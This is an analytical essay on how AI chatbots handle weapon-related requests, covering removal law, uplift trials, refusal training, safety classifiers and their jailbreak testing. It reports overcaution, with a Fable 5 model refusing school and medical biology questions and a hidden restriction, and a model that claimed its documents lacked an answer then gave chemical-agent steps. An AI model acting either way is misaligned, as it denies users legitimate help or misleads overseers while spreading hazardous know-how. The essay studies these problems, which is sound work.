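The study also shows that a model's reason for refusing matters. Without documents, Phi declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. Given unrelated articles about gardening, it declined because they didn't mention the subject. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common when the articles lacked the answer, and even more common when the articles were unrelated. Such a refusal could turn into an answer as soon as somebody reposted the missing page, so anyone who tests a model only with harmless documents may overestimate its safeguards.

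Some safeguards did work when the answer was available. Given a suitable document, Phi correctly answered 92% of harmless questions from another test but gave the harmful information in only 41% of cases. Qwen was less reliable. Three automated safety classifiers, voting on each response, flagged more of Qwen's as harmful when it had articles on the same topic than when it had none, even though the articles did not contain the answers. In one example, a model wrote that the documents lacked what the user wanted, then listed steps for dispersing a chemical agent anyway. Removing the page with the answer is not enough if related pages can prompt a model to supply it from memory.

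### Whether removal law covers a private answer

The EU's one-hour removal rule covers some weapon instructions, but three definitions in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2021) make it hard to apply to a private chat:

- a hosting service provider stores information "provided by and at the request of a content provider";
- a content provider is a user whose information the host has stored and disseminated to the public;
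- dissemination to the public means making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people.

The regulation almost certainly doesn't cover a private generated answer. The user of a chatbot provides the question, but the model writes the answer, and only the user can see it. The regulation's preamble also excludes emails and private messages. A removal order must give an exact web address, and even if a saved chat has one, the next user's answer will be somewhere else. A user who posts the answer on a public website, however, becomes a content provider, and the authorities can order the host to remove it.

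Some features of chatbots fall between these cases. Paying ChatGPT users can write instructions and upload documents to create a custom version, called a custom GPT, and publish it for others to use. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public custom GPTs make ChatGPT partly an online platform. An authority could plausibly order OpenAI to remove one that contained a bomb manual. Lorente and Gardhouse think that a conversation shared through a link doesn't count as public dissemination because other users can't search for it, though that seems less clear once someone posts the link publicly.

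The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's broader law on online services, raises a similar problem. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which handle information from their users. But a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt. If writing the answer counts as creating content, the provider looks more like a publisher and loses the intermediary's protection from liability. Bassini and Palumbo would still apply the DSA to chatbots, because providers would then have binding duties to manage risks in exchange for that protection.

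Others think part of the law already applies. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks* argues that chatbots are hosts because they store prompts at their users' request, so they must accept notices about illegal content and obey orders to act against it. Lorente and Gardhouse also consider prompts to be hosted material, but they don't consider the model's outputs to be. Even if a court agreed that a chatbot hosts prompts, an order to delete one would not stop the model from answering the same question for someone else.

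On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to public security. These duties suit generated text better than removal orders do, because they apply to how the service works and don't require anyone to find a particular item.

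It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT is covered by the EU's designation of it as a search engine. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites a Politico report that the designation may exclude most conversations. The article also argues that calling ChatGPT a platform could have implied that its answers were other people's content, which might have shielded OpenAI from liability.

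Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a search engine's legal duty to assess its "related systems" may extend to the chat function. The Commission's statement gives this reading some support. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and said it could investigate related systems where applicable.

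A separate law, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Next Web reports that an expert group singled out nuclear and biological weapons among these risks, and that the Commission began enforcing the duties in August 2026. For weapon instructions, the AI Act is probably more useful than removal law, since it applies to the model before anyone asks it a question.

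British law has a similar gap. The Online Safety Act's rules for user-to-user services cover content that one user generates, uploads or shares and another user may encounter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how this limited Ofcom when Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, produced illegal images. Ofcom could examine whether X had protected its users from seeing the images there, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them.

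The EU may still change its removal rules. Despite its title, Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) reports only that the Commission said in February it would complete an evaluation. The Commission can accompany the evaluation with proposals for new legislation, as FRA notes. Adding chatbots to the list of covered services would not be enough, because the regulation would still apply only to information that a user supplied and a host made public.

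## The argument that the information is already available

Stopping a model from writing weapon instructions prevents harm only if the instructions would have given someone help he could not otherwise get. A common objection is that the information is already available. Libraries have held bomb manuals for decades, and anyone can read Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, so a model that explains either is repeating what its user could have looked up.

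The objection relies on counterfactual availability, which is what a person could have found or worked out if this source had not supplied it. In full, it runs:

1. The information is already published.
2. A person who asks a model for it could have found it without the model.
3. Finding it is about as useful as being told it.
4. So the model's answer adds little risk, and withholding the answer does little good.

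A curious teenager could find a great deal in a university library, but he probably won't go there. The argument therefore has to be about what people would actually do rather than what they could do, which makes each premise a matter of degree.

Suppose a model refuses to answer someone. Let *a* be the chance that the information is published somewhere, *f* the chance that this person then finds it, and *u* the usefulness of what he finds, as a fraction of the usefulness of the model's answer. On average, he would get a share *afu* of the model's help anyway, so refusing removes the remaining 1 − *afu*. With invented values of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.8 for the teenager, *afu* is 0.46 and refusing removes 54% of the help. For a trained chemist with a plan, the values might be 0.99, 0.95 and 0.95, and refusing would remove only 11%.

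All three premises are more true than false for the teenager, but the conclusion still fails for him because their shortfalls compound. The formula can also favour the objection. If the model's answer is wrong and the library's manual is right, *u* is greater than 1 and the model may have made the public safer.

### Marginal risk

The most careful version of the argument comes from a debate about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk that these models create compared with a stated baseline, such as web search or a model that its developer keeps on its own computers. They ask anyone who claims that a model is dangerous to:

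- name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
- describe how much of this risk already exists without open models;
- describe the existing defences;
- give evidence that open models add to the risk;
- consider how easily defenders could respond;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

In this version of the argument, the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions, and they haven't met it until they have made the comparison. Someone can hold this view without claiming that published information is harmless. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their list and found six incomplete, though they add that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger. They also note that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case it would be better to intervene later, for instance when somebody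 tries to buy materials.

In one worked example, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders can use the models too. In another, they found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, even though Photoshop was already available to everyone and could produce them. Open image models made the problem much worse because they let people with no editing skill make the pictures and adapt a model to a particular victim.

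The answer can also depend on the baseline. If developers compare each new model only with the last one, every step may look harmless. Suppose ten successive models each raise a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the one before. Together they multiply the chance by 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. A comparison with web search alone would show the whole increase.

### Scoring what an answer adds to a search

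In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's answer is already public. Their test has 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law. Other language models do most of the scoring, giving each answer one rating for whether somebody could carry it out and another for whether it adds anything to what a search finds.

To rate executability, the scoring program writes a ten-item checklist for the question before it looks at the answer. The items cover the resources needed, the steps and the ways to confirm the result. Some items are "blockers", without which the procedure won't work. The program scores how fully the answer meets each item and searches again for anything it may have missed. An answer that fails a blocker starts with a low rating, however much other detail it contains. A reviewing model then sets the final rating, *E*,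 from 1 to 4.

To rate net-new risk, the program extracts up to ten technical claims from the answer and searches the web and specialist databases for each. It rates how easy each claim is to find and how hard it would be to combine the sources into what the model wrote. An answer can therefore count as new even if every claim in it is public. The government made a similar argument about Morland's article. The final rating, *N*, again runs from 1 to 4.

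The overall score is

*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*)/8,

where *H* is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, and *R* is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. Take a question with a severity of 4. A fully executable answer that adds nothing to a search (*E* = 4, *N* = 1) scores 2.5 out of a possible 4. Someone who accepted the availability argument would score it near zero. Even an answer that is neither usable nor new scores 1. The overall score thus assumes that public information can be harmful when a model supplies it, so only *N* by itself can help test the argument.

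Across 31 systems, the average *N* of each system's answers ranged from about 1.2 to 2.3. Grok-4.1-Fast gave the most executable answers, with an average *E* of 3.3, but its average *N* was only 2.1. On this evidence the first premise holds up fairly well, since the systems' usable answers mostly contained things a good search could find. But an average can hide exceptions. If one answer in three scored 4 and the rest scored 1, the average would be only 2.

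Web-searching "deep research" agents scored 32% higher overall than ordinary models, on average. The deep research version of OpenAI's o3 scored higher than the ordinary version because it refused 45% of the questions instead of 82%. Its *N* was slightly lower (1.9 instead of 2.1) and its *E* was also lower, so finding more obscure material doesn't explain its higher score.

Li and colleagues checked the ratings against those of three doctoral candidates, who spent about an hour and a half on each of 173 questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the candidates' agreement was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk, but only 0.57 when they gave a single rating for harm. People apparently disagree about how dangerous an answer is partly because they weigh executability and net-new risk differently.

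The overall score was less convincing in another check. Li and colleagues altered critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work, but the average score fell by only about 27%, partly because the formula still counts severity and novelty when an answer is useless. Another weakness is that language models generated the questions, and many concern subjects unrelated to weapons, such as economics. Most importantly, SciHazard compares an answer with what a well-designed search program can find, and a novice may search much less well.

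### What people find when they look

Early experiments with people supported the argument. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, small teams role-played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Kapoor and colleagues cited this study and one by OpenAI as evidence that models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

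In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models from mid-2025 and got a very different result. They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, with scientific and programming backgrounds, each worked under only one of these conditions.

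Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The experts could use the internet but not models. They had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

This is strong evidence against the second premise for problems of this kind. The internet-only group had hours and still missed much of what the models could supply. But many of the problems required reasoning as well as searching, so the correct answers may not have been on any page, and the study therefore measured reconstruction too. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some participants evidently received good advice and still gave worse answers.

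### Novices in a laboratory

A correct answer from a model is not enough to build a working biological weapon. The best public test of how much models help with practical work is a randomised trial from summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial tested what they could do when nothing blocked hazardous requests.

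Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus used in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which supplies to use. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

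The estimated ratio of 0.79 fits the third premise, but the interval is too wide to conclude that being told by a model was no better than finding things online. It is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people completed the sequence, and if two more in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

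Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success, and only a 73% chance if models had tripled them. The trial therefore can't rule out a doubling.

The other results show some signs of a smaller benefit. The model group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In the task of growing cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. They pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

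The researchers chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Its interval includes both no effect and a negative effect. Still, the analysis makes a very large effect on a typical task less likely, at least for these participants and these models.

The participants' experience suggests why the third premise is partly right for laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells conveys some of the tacit knowledge that text leaves out. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices struggled to get accurate help from them. Over the eight weeks, participants using models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced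 that models would have helped.

Newer models can't explain the difference from Zhang and colleagues' fourfold result, because both studies used models from about the same time. A model can do nearly all of a computer problem for its user, but in a laboratory the user still has to carry out the work and notice when it goes wrong. The studies also measured different things, so 4.16 and 1.42 aren't estimates of the same effect.

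Mid-2025 models are now several generations old. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 at the start, and by November 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A model that no longer made mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles that held participants back. People may also now be better at questioning models than the participants were after four hours of training. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

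### Developers' own tests in 2026

Developers can test their models before release and with the safeguards removed, so their results are more current than most academic work. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

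In June 2026, Anthropic published more extensive work on Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it said this was hard to establish with full confidence. It concluded that the model was close to CB-2 but had not reached it.

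Three exercises with people informed this judgement:

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapon planning | Seven chemists with PhDs, using the model | Three with the internet only | Moderate uplift, according to Anthropic |
| Biological attack scenario | Five teams of three, using the model | No group without the model | Teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
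| Defending a crop against disease | Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using models | Plant disease specialists against generalists, all with the model | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Independent experts graded the work in all three scenarios. Only the chemists had a comparison group without the model, and that group had three people, so one unusually good or bad performer could change the result a lot. In the biological scenario, the teams judged for themselves how much the model had helped, and people who have just spent many hours with a tool may misjudge how they would have done without it.

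Anthropic considers the crop exercise its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 can replace specialists. The teams took 16 hours, and the experts who graded their work estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise did not test that estimate. Generalists might also have matched the specialists without help, if the task depended less on specialist knowledge than its designers thought.

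Anthropic reports that the model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely came up with anything reviewers considered new, which supports the first premise of the availability argument. But if the experts' estimate is even roughly right, it undermines the third premise, because weeks of reading and planning are much less convenient than two days with a model.

The card also gives reasons for caution in judging the danger. Mythos 5 presented over-optimistic plans, invented citations and made calculation errors. It stated invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, so catching them required working out the figures independently. An expert can do that but a novice often can't, so a beginner's experience could be very different from the chemists'. Nobody tested the biological designs physically, so their value is a matter of expert opinion, as it was for the bomb design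 in the Nth Country Experiment.

Anthropic does not find the same uplift in all its models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that the model would give "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes later results from a card. Anthropic's graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2, the November model, would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. Both figures are much lower than the 72.5 days for Mythos 5, but the tasks were different, so they don't mean that the newer models are less helpful. Most participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Still, no submission scored more than 3 out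 of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found that the model was below CB-2.

Thezvi agrees with that decision but worries that a series of modest improvements could make it hard to notice when a model becomes much more dangerous. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's similar finding about Mythos 5.1, points out that such findings depend heavily on exercises with people. Those exercises are slow and involve few participants, so a developer that releases models every few weeks will struggle to run large ones.

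Anthropic is also judging its own products. It has a commercial reason to conclude that a model is safe enough to sell, and perhaps another to suggest that it is powerful. Outside graders only partly solve this problem, since the company chooses the tasks and writes the conclusions. The tests also measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, but the public version of Mythos 5.2, called Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security.

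### Chatbots in criminal investigations

On 1 January 2025 a serving American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information that was already on the internet, which is the first premise of the availability argument, and that it had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. In May a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program, and they charged another man with supplying him with chemicals.

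Both cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that either attacker needed one. The Justice Department's 1997 report had the same difficulty showing that suspects needed the manuals they owned. The Las Vegas attacker was a US Army special forces soldier and may well have had other sources. The Palm Springs bomber had an accomplice, according to the charges.

Chatbots will also appear in more investigations simply because more people use them. If 40% of adults ask chatbots practical questions, and attackers do so at the same rate, investigators will find such conversations in about 40% of cases, even if the answers never made an attack more likely or more deadly. If usage rises to 80% a few years later, the share of cases with such conversations will double without any change in the risk.

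OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either. Even if the information is on the internet, the attacker might not have found it, or might have misunderstood it without an explanation. A chat log can be evidence that he needed the model if it shows that he had already tried a website and failed, and that the model then corrected his mistake. If he already had a working manual and only asked the model to confirm it, that would suggest he didn't need the model.

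More recent cases involve people with far more expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one case involved a foreign military laboratory's research on a mosquito-borne disease. A military laboratory has colleagues, journals and equipment, so this one could probably have continued without Claude. Its scientists presumably used the model because it saved them time or effort. Blocking them may have slowed them down, but the disclosure doesn't include enough information to tell how much.

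### The same argument against takedown

The availability argument works at least as well against takedown. In the earlier example of ten websites with the same instructions, a host that receives a removal request can answer that readers could find the instructions on the other nine sites, and that those copies are just as useful. The claim about usefulness is stronger for the host than for a model, because the other copies are identical, while a web page usually differs from an answer written for one person's situation.

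In the earlier formula, *a* and *u* are both 1 for the manual, so only the chance of finding another copy matters. With the same invented values for *f*, removing one copy stops 40% of the teenagers who would have read it there and 5% of the chemists. Withholding the model's answer removed 54% of the help to the teenager and 11% of the help to the chemist. A person can therefore oppose takedown because copies remain and still support refusal, if he thinks the model is more helpful than the page. But it's inconsistent to support takedown because it makes information harder to find and then dismiss refusal just because the information is available elsewhere.

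However, if another company's model will answer the same question, the user only has to open a second website, and the answer there may be just as good. Both *f* and *u* are then close to 1, and a single provider that refuses achieves little more than a single host that takes down a file.

The argument is also weak because every host or model provider can make it at once. Each of the ten hosts can truthfully say that removing its own copy would make little difference because of the other nine. If they all act on this, all ten copies stay online, although removing them all would have made the manual much harder to find. Ten model providers could reason the same way. Each may add almost nothing to the risk when the information is available from the others, even though together they add a lot.

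The argument is therefore much stronger as a defense of one supplier than as an objection to a rule that binds all of them. The right baseline for judging a law that covers every large provider is what people could still find if they all complied. This includes information from libraries, websites outside the law's reach and models that people have already downloaded.

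## Refusal by a hosted model

A hosted model can refuse because its developer trained it to, or because separate software blocks the request or the answer. Large providers generally use both. Some developers also train models to give the safe part of an answer and leave out the rest. These methods rely on different information, so they make different mistakes.

### Training a model to decline

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to refuse. Each sensitive request belongs to a category, such as illicit activity, and each category has a written policy. The training works roughly like this:

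1. A model receives a request together with the policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, checks the answers and discards any that break it.
3. The developer trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory.
4. The model then answers many more requests, and a program rewards it for complying or refusing correctly. This stage is called reinforcement learning.

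The resulting model has to infer the user's intent from the conversation, and wording can mislead it. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same technical information about igniting fireworks from a distance. Neither stated a harmful purpose, but o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Such a model can refuse an innocent person who phrases a question badly and still help someone dangerous.

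Some inconsistency comes from the policies. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. In its published rules, OpenAI told its models to assume good intentions and also to withhold some risky information. If a risky question might come from a researcher, either answering or refusing can break a rule.

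### Safe partial answers

Yuan and colleagues propose judging the safety of the answer instead of the user's intent. With their approach, called safe completion, a model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but no working instructions. The model still declines if even a general answer would be unsafe or the user has announced a plan to hurt someone, and it offers a safer alternative where it can.

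The main change is in the reinforcement learning stage. A program scores each answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a question has both legitimate and harmful uses. With invented scores, four possible answers might earn these rewards:

| Answer | *s* | *h* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
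| General explanation with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The general explanation scores six times as high as the bare refusal, so the model learns to explain what it safely can. But the borderline answer scores slightly higher still. The method therefore depends on a scoring program that detects the details that matter and penalises them heavily enough, which is hard without knowing how expert the reader is. A user may also be able to combine several partial answers that are safe on their own, as in the compilation argument about Morland's article.

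OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but also differed from o3 in many other ways. On about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was malicious.

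The researchers also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Among GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the relative difference across all answers was larger.

The new training may not explain all of that difference. In the controlled comparison on the same 620 prompts, the safe-completion version was about as safe as the version trained to refuse, and more helpful by roughly half a point on a four-point scale. The best-supported claim is therefore that safe completion makes answers more useful without making them less safe.

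Language models did most of the grading, but human reviewers broadly agreed with them. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, the human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe and 85% of o3's. But reviewers without specialist training may miss the technical detail that makes an answer dangerous, and OpenAI was testing its own products.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

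A provider can also put classifiers around a model and retrain them without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes sample requests and answers on these subjects, and software translates and rewords them to add variety. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results.

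The input classifier checks the request before the model answers, so it can't take the answer's content into account. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold, but it can miss an answer whose meaning depends on the request. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. About 183 actively took part. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

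A more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The model blocked over 95% of automatically generated attacks with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

These results come from different systems, so they don't support a single combined claim. People attacked the strict prototype, but the version with few wrong refusals was tested only against automated attacks. The refusal figure is also fairly uncertain, because 0.38% of the 5,000 sampled conversations is only 19.

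### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs less computation, in which a classifier reads the answer together with the request. In the final version, a linear probe first checks every exchange. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already calculates while writing, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe can be very sensitive because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

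Anthropic compared four designs. A serious failure here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
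| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing, but wrong refusals fell by only about a third. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% from 2025, although the older design's rate was 0.073% in their own side-by-side test. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

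The evidence on robustness is promising but thin. Testers found one serious failure of the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's failure rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage design without a probe, but this took considerable effort and automated tools.

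Other companies also try to make screening more efficient. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect misuse for cyberattacks, and OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which exchanges need a slower, more thorough check. OpenAI sometimes runs that check in parallel to avoid delaying the user. A dangerous answer could then reach the user before the check finishes, and refusal would lose its main advantage over takedown.

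### When attackers are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Only about one in 527 blocked requests would be malicious, so a block is very weak evidence that a user is dangerous.

The filter is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *L* be the average harm prevented by stopping a malicious request and *c* the average harm caused by a wrong block. Then 95*L* must be greater than 50,000*c*, so *L* must be more than about 526 times *c*. If a wrong block wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, stopping a malicious request has to prevent more than about $526 of expected harm. That is plausible for requests about weapons that could kill thousands of people, even if very few malicious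 requests would lead to an attack. It is much less plausible for minor mischief, or if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere.

A filter with a low average error rate can still burden some users heavily. If 1% of the requests concern biology and the filter makes all its mistakes there, it blocks about half of the 100,000 biology requests and almost nothing else. A biology teacher would find the service nearly unusable, even though the provider could truthfully report that it wrongly blocks only 0.5% of all requests.

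The 95% figure is measured per request, so someone who keeps trying may eventually get an answer, although the repeated blocks give the provider a reason to examine the account.

### The burden on researchers and teachers

A problem similar to the biology teacher's arose in 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported complaints in July that the safeguards were flagging school-level questions.

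Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested the model on eight sets of medical and biological questions. In six of the sets, it refused between 8% and 99.4% of the questions. In a set based on the US medical licensing exam, it refused 17.4%, while GPT-5 refused none and two older Claude models refused almost none. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 questions in that set. For 215 of these, all three other models gave the correct answer, so most of the questions Fable 5 missed were not especially hard.

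The highest refusal rate was for diagnosing rare diseases, and many of the blocked cases involved children with inherited metabolic disorders. These refusals are difficult to justify as protection against weapons.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains why the company used a broad filter. It allowed the model to be released for other uses weeks or months earlier than a precise filter would have, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This reasoning is much like Judge Warren's argument about the disparity of risk, and it also works only if the restriction makes a catastrophe less likely.

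Anthropic also argues that a blocked user still gets help, since a less capable model, currently Opus 5 for biology, answers instead. That argument works well for somebody asking about a blood test. However, Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of a substitute model in any of their 1,945 refused requests, probably because they connected directly to the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who connect their software directly have to set it up themselves.

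The same help page says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can be blocked because of text somebody else wrote. Users are also charged for some refused biology requests, which Anthropic says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A researcher can therefore be charged for a request that the filter refused by mistake.

Filters can improve, however. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gave no figure for how many more it misses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so the update helps patients and teachers more than professional biologists. For professionals,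 Anthropic's approach is to verify them and give them wider access.

Later models still have the problem. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the biologist's blog bede.im, describes a September test with a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. An expert scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One question with one judge is weak evidence of the models' general quality, but the test shows how refusal can push a legitimate researcher towards models that their developers can't monitor.

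Users also can't challenge a refusal they don't know about. Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on some requests about developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible after researchers objected. Visible refusals give attackers some feedback, but hidden ones leave honest users with worse answers and no explanation.

### Differences between providers

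Refusal rates vary widely between providers. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. The top four models were all Claude models.

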